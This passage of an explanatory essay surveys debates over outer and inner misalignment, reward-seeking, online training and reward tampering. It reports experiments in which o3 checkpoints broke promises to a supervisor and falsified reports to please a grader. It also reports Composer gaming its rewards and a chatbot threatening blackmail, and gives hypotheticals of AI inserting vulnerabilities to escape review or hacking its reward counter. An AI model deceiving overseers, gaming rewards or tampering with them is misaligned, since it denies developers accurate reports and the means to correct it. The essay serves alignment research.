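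Holding other features fixed also requires outcomes in which one feature varies while the others don't. A researcher who examined the pull-request systems only on their 1,000 training requests would find that merges and usefulness both correlated perfectly with value, so they could not control for one while testing the other.

The last step is to compare the goals with human preferences over some set of outcomes, and the result depends on the set. Suppose people value a useful request at 1 and a useless one at 0, while a system values a merged request at 1 and a rejected one at 0. Over the 1,000 training requests, the correlation between the two is perfect. If we include the 10,000 useless requests that captives merged, it falls to

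$$\frac{700 \times 300 - 10{,}000 \times 0}{\sqrt{10{,}700 \times 300 \times 700 \times 10{,}300}} \approx 0.04.$$

The system's goal is the same in both calculations. Anyone worried about human farms would include them. But in a very unfamiliar environment, someone also has to establish what people prefer there, and evaluators who agreed throughout training may disagree about that.

### An experiment on whose side a model takes

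Researchers can learn something about a model's goals by changing its beliefs and watching what it does, without examining its network. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this approach to test whether a language model aims to do whatever its *grader* scores highly. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in training. This goal fits the training rewards at least as well as the goal the developers had in mind. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

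Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat in a video game that learned to spin around for points. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A model can also seek reward without reward hacking. For example, it might consider writing code that only passes the tests, but write an honest solution because it thinks a grader would probably catch the hack.

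A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, a researcher has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Stating this in the prompt works badly, because models may not believe it, or may recognise a test and do what they think the tester wants.

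#### Teaching opposite beliefs

The team instead trained models on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks, company memos and other documents that all described the same fictional facts. In one set, OpenAI's grader gave higher scores to Python code that used list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on longer loops. Each side had about 4,600 documents. They described only what each side preferred, never how AI models responded, so that a model couldn't copy behaviour it had read about.

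The team needed the second party because, in early trials, a model taught only one party's preference often assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and used comprehensions.

The team therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers some feature and a rival party prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences are swapped. Let $a$ be the share of the first copy's answers that have the feature, and $b$ the share of the second copy's. The measure of reward-seeking is

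$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. Each term is a logit, which lets the team compare common features with rare ones.

They tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

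#### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiment used four snapshots, or checkpoints, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The team tested three features of coding style with every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Testing each pairing in both directions for each feature took 36 trained copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become generally more responsive to authority.

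A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
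| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |
| Difference in logits | 0.7 | 4.2 |

In one case, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless the model finished the task, made the promise, and broke it. A similar gap appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

The late checkpoint was honest in 91% of the cases where it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only those cases might have concluded that honesty was one of its goals.

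#### How far the result goes

These figures describe checkpoints without safety training, not the public version of o3, and they cover only coding tasks and a few tests of honesty. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and the promise task but mixed on two other sets, perhaps because the models recalled the invented facts less often there. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that the documents differed in some unnoticed way that favoured one party.

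*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the finding. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo had a different training history from o3, so both results could be correct. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models reward-seeking.

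The method can't show whether the grader's approval is a final goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or only to keep developers from modifying it. Distinguishing these motives would take something closer to Ngo's measurements inside the network. There has been some progress on this. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Claude Fable 5 model represents environments differently depending on how easily it can exploit them for reward. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This shows that the representation affects the model's behaviour, but not that the model values approval.

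#### Can better rewards remove the goal?

Developers could discourage CoinRun's policy from running to the wall by moving the coin, but they can't separate the grader's approval from the reward in the same way, because changing what earns the reward also changes what the grader approves of. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, warns that penalising bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model more about what the grader penalises. By Ngo's division, reward-seeking would be inner misalignment, unless mistakes in the rewards had encouraged it.

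A reward-seeking model also has to extend the reward to new situations. When there is no grader, it isn't clear what "whatever the grader scores highly" means. The model could do what a good grader would reward if there were one, and so behave well. It could look for some other signal to maximize. If it sought approval only to protect another goal, it could stop seeking approval. The choice among these extensions affects what the model does as well as how researchers label it.

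### Why might training favour reward-seeking?

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a model that thinks about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022, argues that training strengthens whatever computations led to reward. If thoughts about reward weren't among those computations, there is no reason to expect training to strengthen such thoughts. A model could in principle earn high reward by memorising a good action for every situation in training.

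*Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking should spread anyway. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't. With a single training environment, and leaving out some details, the model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha\, p\,(1-p)\,(s_R - s_L).$$

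Here $p$ is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the average rewards with and without such reasoning. Reward-seeking becomes more common while $s_R$ is larger than $s_L$. But both kinds of attempt improve with practice, and if ordinary problem-solving catches up quickly, $s_R - s_L$ shrinks to zero before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can also become common without an early advantage if it improves fast enough.

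Training in more environments changes the result because of transfer, where practice in one environment helps in another. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts. In a single environment, it can use all of them to perfect a trick that works only there. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 environments, it gets only 100 to practice each local trick, but it can use all 10,000 to practice working out what the grader rewards.

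In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could prevail from a very low starting probability if training included enough environments. Each tenfold drop in that probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor. The essay's hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This would be a problem for developers, because more varied training is also the usual remedy for goals like the one the CoinRun agent learned.

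The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the model do it while thinking about the grader, and that every attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all. A commenter suggested that thinking about the grader should also have a disadvantage. If thinking about the grader mostly relies on skills the model needs anyway, the extra reasoning may not be worth learning.

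*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such assumptions with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training methods.

Even if more varied training does favour general strategies, the result may not be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that fit training as well as possible, and says there is no special reason to expect it over the others. It adds that inoculation prompting might allow aligned motivations to fit training nearly as well.

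### A wrong concept or a mixture of goals?

A model that seeks approval has one fairly clear goal, but other misaligned systems may not. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares two AI systems that seemed to make people happy throughout training.

The first system pursues a slightly wrong concept of happiness. The concept matched people's own while the system was weak, but once the system can do more, it gives isolated people opioids, which fit its concept of happiness. The second had a mixture of goals, none of them happiness, that happened to balance in a way that made people happy in training. Suppose it wanted laughter and long conversations, and at first could get these only from cheerful people. It no longer needs cheerful people once it can generate recorded laughter and talk to copies of itself.

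By Ngo's definition, the first system has one flawed final goal, and the second has several final goals, none of which is happiness. Soares thinks the two need different solutions. Developers must make the first system's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, but with the second they must start by getting the system to care about one concept in particular.

He also dislikes the word "misgeneralisation" for either, especially the second. In his comparison with human evolution, people never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they weren't misgeneralising it when they invented condoms.

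Lauro Langosco classes the drugged happiness as misspecification and the mixture of goals as misgeneralisation. A commenter saw no real difference, since both systems have the wrong goal and a mixture of goals could be redescribed as one complicated goal. Ngo's definition gives some basis for separating the two cases, because a single concept and a set of unrelated ones should look different inside a network. Researchers can use that difference only if they can tell where one representation ends and another begins.

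Soares worries that conflating the two cases makes both easy to dismiss. When people tell him that a smarter system would know what they meant by happiness, he agrees, and notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging everyone doesn't count. But a system can understand the human concept perfectly well while acting on a different one.

### How does a goal extend to new cases?

Suppose developers solve both of Soares's problems for now, so that a system's only final goal is the concept they intended. That concept still has to apply to situations that neither they nor the system has encountered.

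*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) calls this the problem of concept extrapolation. Byrnes imagines developers who find the concept "human flourishing" inside a powerful AI system and make it the system's strongest desire. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, perhaps with health, freedom, friendship and contentment. These usually go together, but in a strange enough situation an action might fit some of them very well and others very badly. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, and expects new technology to create much odder situations.

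A person who met such a case would think about it from several angles, notice how each felt, and eventually reach a view. Byrnes doesn't know what the AI system would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the confused concept with new ones it had no feelings about and become indifferent.

He thinks people underestimate this problem because of an illusion. Words like "flourishing" and "helpfulness" largely mean "good", much as "firm" and "obstinate" can describe the same behaviour with approval or disapproval. When people ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions and say yes if it seems good to them. The concept seems to extend well to every new case only because they use those reactions to decide each one. An AI system that had learned the concept from examples wouldn't have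 those reactions.

In one respect, a system's goal extends to new situations more clearly than a reward does, because a researcher can put the system in a new situation and see what it prefers. No observation shows what score the original reward would have given a coerced merge. But the system may not have the preference until it encounters the situation, and by then it may be too late to change that preference.

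Developers could try to avoid the problem by giving the system a goal based on a concept that stays precise in every future the system could bring about. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but he knows of no such concept that would also be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly and useful enough to help protect society from other AI systems.

#### Don't current models already do this?

Language models usually give sensible answers when asked whether a science-fiction scenario is an example of human flourishing. Byrnes argues that such scenarios aren't truly new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects powerful AI to face situations as unfamiliar as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

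A commenter argued that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it picked up from human writing and from later training on Anthropic's principles. The model may not need human instincts for this, because much of human morality is learned. Before the eighteenth century, few people objected to slavery even when they saw it every day, and hardly anyone had the intuitions behind utilitarianism. The commenter also doubted that people extend their values well, since an ancient Egyptian might think modern people had got morality wrong.

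Byrnes partly conceded, writing that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong" and agreeing that current language models are basically fine. He credited this mainly to their training on human writing, and gave three reasons why it might not last. He expects a future kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people. Even if imitation remains, reinforcement learning will probably increasingly influence behaviour. And competition may favour systems that are more determined and more willing to bend rules.

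The o3 results give the second reason some support, because those checkpoints sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning continued. But the checkpoints had received no safety training, whereas the model the commenter described had.

Researchers also disagree about how bad a failure of concept extrapolation would be. Some expect human extinction, and others expect a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards expecting obvious disasters, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

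#### How human-like do the concepts have to be?

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, has argued that an AI system's concepts can differ from ours without making the system dangerous. He made this argument in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts that if a system optimised the whole future for a slightly wrong goal, the result could be nearly worthless to people. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such systems can tolerate more error.

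He imagines one system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. The second system could still be safe, because the two concepts might also agree in the unfamiliar cases that matter. People's concepts of honesty differ too, but if Bob and Sally disagree about what counts as honest only in far-fetched examples, and Sally would be honest in some unusual situation, Bob probably would be as well.

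Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. A network whose concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours can still sort most new photographs correctly. Searching for the *most* cat-like image possible would be much riskier, because the search would favour images on which the network's concept and ours differ. He thinks honesty should work like sorting photographs. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest one.

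However, the search can return when the system chooses between plans on other grounds. Suppose schmonesty catches 99% of dishonest plans, and a system trying to make money considers 1,000 dishonest plans. About ten will pass. If any of the ten would make more money than every honest plan, the system will choose a dishonest one, so the concept's 1% error rate is a poor guide to how often the system will be dishonest. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour". His answer is partly to limit what the system can do, so that few dangerous plans are available to it.

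He also accepts that strange concepts make behaviour harder to predict, and that a change in the system's model of the world could alter what its concepts refer to, as in de Blanc's ontological crises. A concept of lying that depended on one picture of physics might stop applying under another. He bases his optimism on evidence that current models already follow instructions fairly well in somewhat unfamiliar situations. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down chances to take power.

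## What changes if the system keeps being trained while in use?

The definitions so far assume that training ends before the system enters a new situation. Ngo doubts that developers will train very capable AI this way. He expects online training, which continues while the system is in use, and adapts his definitions to it in "framing 3" of *Outer vs inner misalignment*. He calls this framing fairly speculative.

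Online training removes part of the problem of extending a reward to new situations. If an evaluator scores a coerced merge and the score updates the policy, that merge has an actual reward, so nobody needs to work out what the reward would have been. The main question is then how fast the policy's goals change in response.

The system's goals may change easily if training continues during use, because very capable systems will probably learn a lot from a few examples. Developers who noticed misbehaviour could then quickly train it away. If such a system still caused a disaster, better rewards during use could have prevented it, so Ngo calls this an *online outer alignment failure*.

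Developers may have to penalise many examples of misbehaviour before a system's goals change. Even a system that learns quickly could keep its goals because, like a reward-seeking model, it might learn from a penalty only which behaviour gets caught. People learn quickly too, but they often keep their desire to survive, or drives they acquired in childhood, despite a lot of negative experience.

If a system whose goals are hard to change causes a disaster, Ngo looks for the main cause in earlier training, when the goals may have been easier to change, rather than in the rewards given during use. He then classifies the failure using his previous test. If better rewards during that earlier training could have prevented the disaster, it is outer misalignment, but not *online* outer misalignment.

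One commenter thought feedback might stop mattering, because a system that didn't want to change could secretly alter its own training so that penalties had no effect. Another noted that Ngo describes training as something that happens to a system and leaves out how the system might respond.

### When does correction come too late?

A system's goals might take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates to change. Ngo doesn't think his definition needs a fixed boundary, but he suggests one based on how quickly a system could cause a catastrophe. He takes the idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose essay *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and only the system's average behaviour does, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do irreversible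 harm, for example by disabling human control over training. Under Ngo's boundary, a failure is online outer misalignment if the stakes were low and better feedback could have changed the goals in time.

Suppose a system misbehaves in every action until its goal changes, and evaluators notice and correctly penalise every instance.

| Updates needed to change the goal | Actions per update | Actions before the goal changes | Actions before harm is irreversible | Does feedback work in time? |
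|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | No |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 50,000 | No |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 10 | No |

If a system is updated after every action and harm becomes irreversible after ten actions, a goal that takes 1,000 updates to correct will have received only 1% of them by then, so even perfect feedback would come too late. A goal that takes only five updates to correct is still dangerous if the system takes 100 actions between updates, because the harm becomes irreversible before the first update.

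If the system needs 50,000 actions to do irreversible harm, the developers can correct the same persistent goal in time by updating the system after every action, but not by updating it after every hundred. The label therefore depends on the system's goals, how often the company retrains it, and what other safeguards are in place. For example, if a person had to approve every large purchase or software installation, the system might need many more actions to do irreversible harm.

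Christiano also gives a formal definition. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned from then on. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one output can make to this value, and $k$ the delay, in steps, before developers can use a model trained on the latest data. Over $T$ steps, the system should lose at most about

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

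compared with an aligned system, ignoring a constant factor.

If the worst possible output costs \$1 and the delay is 100 steps, the formula allows a loss of \$100,000 over a million outputs, or ten cents per output. Over 100 million outputs it allows \$1 million, or one cent per output. But if a single output could cost a trillion dollars, the formula would allow losses far larger than the system could be worth.

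To argue that online training can achieve this, Christiano writes the total loss as a sum over individual outputs,

$$\sum_t \big[\,U_t(y_t^{*}) - U_t(y_t)\,\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the system's output and $y_t^{*}$ is what an aligned system would have output at that point. Training on accurate scores reduces these differences. For simple learning problems with a convex loss, a standard result keeps the sum in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Neural networks don't satisfy its conditions, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly.

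In a low-stakes setting, a distribution shift would therefore cause a period of bad behaviour, but retraining would end it before the harm became intolerable. Christiano concludes that the main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective, which is roughly outer alignment. This is hard because nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly when some consequences take years to appear.

The overall situation can also be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin that world if people couldn't understand the steps and so kept rewarding those steps. Better feedback could prevent the harm at any time, but nobody would know what feedback to give.

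Ngo expects that it will usually be easier to judge how strongly a system's goals resist change than how high the stakes are, because the stakes depend on how AI will affect the wider world.

### Would it be safer to stop the updates?

If online training can strengthen a bad goal, developers might prefer to turn the training off. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that doing so exchanges one problem for another. He imagines a future AI system with two learning processes. One updates its beliefs, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires to match its rewards, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

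Byrnes thinks that the system must keep updating its beliefs to get anything important done, but that developers could pause the updates to its desires. He uses this distinction to redefine goal misgeneralisation as what happens when a system's motivations go wrong because developers failed to update its desires. He redefines specification gaming as what happens when developers did update its desires and the updates made things worse.

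Suppose the pull-request system already wants merges when its developers stop training it, and it later builds the human farms. This is goal misgeneralisation by Byrnes's definitions. Now suppose it wants to write useful code and its training continues. It is specification gaming if the system is rewarded when a tired programmer merges something useless, then learns to seek out tired programmers, and eventually builds the farms. Neither label depends on how the original reward function would have scored a coerced merge. But some failures will fit both definitions, because a system could build its first farm to satisfy a desire it already had and then receive rewards that strengthened that desire.

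Continued updates risk what Byrnes calls over-sculpting, in which the system's desires fit the reward ever more closely, including any mistakes in it. Stopping the updates risks under-sculpting, in which the system keeps whatever desires it has at the time. Those desires may depend on the order of its training or even on chance, and the system must still apply them to unfamiliar cases, which is the problem of concept extrapolation. Over-sculpting at least makes the system easier to reason about, because developers can study the reward function and ask which strategies it would favour.

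Byrnes doubts that systems learn what developers intended before they discover the loopholes, which is the order that would make stopping training at the right moment work. A system has to model other people's beliefs both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting *caught* misleading them. But people visibly react when they catch it, so he expects it to learn to avoid getting caught first. Stopping training early would then preserve that behavior instead of the intended one.

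He is more hopeful about pausing only some updates. He thinks people learn compassion mainly from others who are physically present, and don't unlearn it whenever they could harm someone far away without consequences. He doesn't know how to build an AI system that works this way, and he offers no overall solution. One commenter liked the distinction but thought the names wrongly suggested a safe middle ground between the two problems, since a system can have both at once.

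A system might also prevent the updates itself by avoiding situations in which rewards would change its desires, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. This would help developers if they liked those desires. Otherwise, the system would have the stubborn goals that worry Ngo, and more feedback might not help, because the system would never enter the situations where developers could give that feedback.

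### How many systems learn while in use?

Very few AI systems in use in 2026 learn this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. They may use feedback from users to train a later version, but the released model's weights stay the same, so a chatbot that remembers someone's name is reading it from stored text.

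*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* defines continual learning more broadly, as any lasting update during use, including the notes that coding agents keep for themselves. Even so, it describes current models as very weak continual learners. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where a network overwrites old abilities as it learns new ones. According to the Oxford article, a model could also forget its safety training, because the same weights store both its abilities and that training. Experimental systems designed for continual learning are nowhere near the scale of a consumer product, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

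The coding company Cursor is an exception. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how it trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so if Cursor replaced the model every five hours, each version would handle about 83 million requests before the next update. The delay between updates is tolerable because a bad suggestion does little harm and the user can ignore it.

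Cursor does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Even Composer's weights are fixed between releases, and each version has to pass tests before it is released.

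The team also caught Composer exploiting its rewards in two ways. At first they discarded examples containing invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one deliberately to avoid a penalty when it was likely to fail a task. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

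Both fit Ngo's description of online outer misalignment, except that the developers corrected them before any disaster. The second would have been easy to miss, since asking a question is often right. A commenter on Christiano's essay now thinks that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem. Cursor's experience gives this some support. But a programmer can usually tell whether code works, and evaluators in other fields may have much less reliable evidence.

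### Who decides the new reward?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder when real users supply the feedback. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But someone still has to decide what users want in a new case and write a reward that reflects it.

The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses a request, after which the user insists that it is for legitimate security testing. Most such users are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even when the user is lying. Each honest user had good reason to approve of the help, so no single reward looks wrong. The feedback was right if it should have scored the help given to that user, but wrong if it should have scored the policy of believing anyone who insists.

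With online training, disagreement between evaluators also affects what the system learns, not just how researchers label a failure. Suppose the widow rates the assistant 9 every evening for 30 days when it speaks in her husband's voice, and her daughter rates it 2 after a single visit. Both would give an ordinary conversation 7. The average of all 31 ratings is about 8.8, which is above 7, so the assistant learns to keep using the voice. If the company instead averages each person's ratings first and then averages the two results, the score is 5.5, and the assistant learns to stop.

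Inconsistent ratings can also slow a correction. If 70% of updates pushed a goal in the right direction and 30% pushed it back equally far, the net progress would be 0.4 steps per update, and a goal that needed 1,000 consistent updates would need about 2,500. If the harm became irreversible after 2,000 updates, the correction would come too late because of the disagreement alone. Cursor's developers face a milder version of this problem, since they need large batches of data to make progress when users' reactions are so noisy. A system might also learn to tell its evaluators apart, and use the husband's voice only when the daughter is away.

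Some researchers hope that online training will let developers correct mistakes soon after they appear. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) lists this as a possible benefit, but warns that a method that teaches a system new skills quickly may be worse at changing its goals. The essay also predicts that much of the training will come from the system's work, where nobody has chosen the rewards with alignment in mind. It compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

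Even quick and consistent feedback comes after the behaviour it scores. The assistant first spoke in the dead man's voice before anyone had rated such a conversation, so applying the original reward to that first evening still requires choosing how to extend the reward to conversations of that kind.

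## Is the outer/inner division still worth using?

People still use the two categories widely, even though some failures fit either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation to explain to policymakers how AI systems come to have unintended goals. Its definition of misspecification includes a poorly chosen goal that a *user* gives to a finished system, so misspecification needn't involve training. An early version of a leading chatbot threatened to blackmail a user, and the report calls it misaligned simply because nobody intended such a message, without assigning the failure to either category.

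Philosophers use the categories too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines whether misalignment would lead to catastrophe, gives reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as two reasons to worry about misaligned AI. Neither label indicates how much harm a failure would do. The paper points out that even a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned.

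### One vocabulary, several meanings

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, divides the causes of misalignment into incorrect training inputs and flawed "cognition", such as beliefs and goals that came from inductive biases. It warns that the two may not be clearly separable, and its own examples support this, since it lists both causes for four of its five scenarios. In one, an AI system that trades stocks is rewarded for making money but penalized if it is caught insider trading. The reward for undetected insider trading is an incorrect input, and the system's habit of tracking whether it would be caught is flawed cognition.

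The exception is a loan system biased against minority applicants, for which the only listed cause is flawed cognition. But biased lending records in the training data would be an obvious incorrect input.

In another version of the pull-request scenario, reviewers miss subtle flaws during training, so the system earns rewards for flawed code. It learns to take shortcuts where nobody is likely to look, and later inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight. The feedback was wrong, but the system also had to extend a habit of small shortcuts into a plan to escape its reviewers.

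Researchers also disagree about how to classify a goal that fits all the training data but has two reasonable interpretations, such as "useful" and "merged". The DeepMind paper says that an underspecified goal can lead to goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats underspecification as a common cause of goal *misspecification*. The failures that are hardest to label after a large distribution shift are therefore inner misalignment in the first paper's terms and outer misalignment in the second's.

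Evan Hubinger has changed his definitions of the two terms. He earlier called a reward function outer aligned if every model that was optimal under it would be aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that systems behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check. Under the newer definition, the simulated claw that hovered in front of the ball barely raises the outer alignment problem, because its overseers could have caught the trick with a second camera.

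In November 2025, Hubinger thought that developers had not yet encountered the outer problem, since people could still judge what models did by reading transcripts. He thought they had encountered the inner problem, but only in an easy form, because models that pretended to be aligned, for example, wrote their real motives in their reasoning. He uses the terms for problems that researchers have to solve, so he doesn't need a rule that sorts every past failure into outer or inner.

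Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't use the division. They treat all of alignment as a question of how far the training objective departs from the one people care about. This covers both a coding model that exploits weak tests and one that fails on cases the tests left out.

### What kind of failure is reward tampering?

Suppose an assistant satisfies 100 requests a day and earns one point for each, which a computer records in its memory. After training, the assistant breaks into that computer, writes a point to memory every second, or 86,400 a day, and ignores its users. The failure is inner misalignment if the original reward was for satisfying requests, since the assistant now earns nothing, but outer misalignment if the reward was whatever number reached the memory.

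In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo imagines a reward function running on hardware that is very easy to hack, and an agent that learns the goal of hacking it. Neither "outer misalignment" nor "inner misalignment" seems quite right to him as a label for this case, and he gives tampering its own category.

Bengio and colleagues say that tampering can be seen as goal misgeneralisation, because developers want a system to pursue the goals people give it, but it learns that tampering brings more reward. They also argue that tampering is the uniquely *correct* way for a reward-maximising system to generalise. The system may have had no chance to tamper during training, but once it understands how its computer works, it can see that each past success put a high reward value in memory, and that it could put the value there itself. They compare the system to a bear cub that does tricks for fish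 but, once fully grown, can take the fish from its trainer's hands.

The bear wanted fish all along, so from its own point of view it hasn't misgeneralised anything. "Misgeneralisation" fits only if we judge the bear by what the trainer hoped it would learn.

The DeepMind paper counts the systems that went from flattery to changing their own reward code as a combination of both categories.

Byrnes shows that the usual definitions can even make tampering look like a success. In *The technical alignment problem*, he calls a system outer aligned if its reward function agrees with the designers' intentions, and inner aligned if its estimates of how good each plan is agree with the reward the plan would bring. He lists tampering, which he calls wireheading, among the challenges to inner alignment, because a desire for reward itself fits any history of rewards. Now consider two estimates that the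 assistant might make of the plan to hack its computer:

| Estimated value of hacking | Actual reward from hacking | Inner aligned? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86,400 | 86,400 | Yes | Hacks the computer |
| −50 | 86,400 | No | Keeps helping users |

The developers want the assistant with the wrong estimate. Byrnes therefore recommends setting the division aside and asking whether each change to the system's estimates moves them closer to what the designers intended. By that test, a change that makes hacking more attractive is bad, even though it makes the system's predictions more accurate.

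Even if these researchers agreed about everything the assistant did and why, they would still label the failure differently, because they compare its behaviour with different things: the developers' wishes, the number in memory, or both. A separate category has one practical advantage, because the label "tampering" suggests a remedy that the other labels don't, which is to secure the computer. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for very capable systems, since people have defeated every conventional safeguard on AI so far.

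### Labels for failures or parts of a plan?

Rohin Shah accepts that some failures are easy to sort, including CoinRun and the boat that spun around for points. He would nevertheless stop using the terms as labels for failures in general. He thinks their useful role is to help organise a plan for building aligned AI, which could have three steps:

1. Decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Create a process that gives good feedback on any action in any situation.
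3. Look for new situations in which the system would act badly, then fix the problem by adding them to training or changing how the system learns.

Creating the feedback process is roughly outer alignment, and finding and fixing bad behaviour in new situations is roughly inner alignment. Shah would still avoid the terms "outer" and "inner" because they seem to mislead people. He would rather ask about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what information the model has that its overseers lack.

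Developers who follow this plan never have to work out what the original reward would have given a coerced merge, a question that may have no answer. If they think of the human farms in advance, they decide what score a coerced merge *should* get and train on it. That decision can still be hard. For the dead husband's voice, they would have to side with the widow or her daughter or find a compromise.

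Paul Christiano uses the terms in a similar way, mostly to describe a two-step plan in which people develop an objective that captures what they want, then build a system that has internalised it. He doesn't think anyone can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner.

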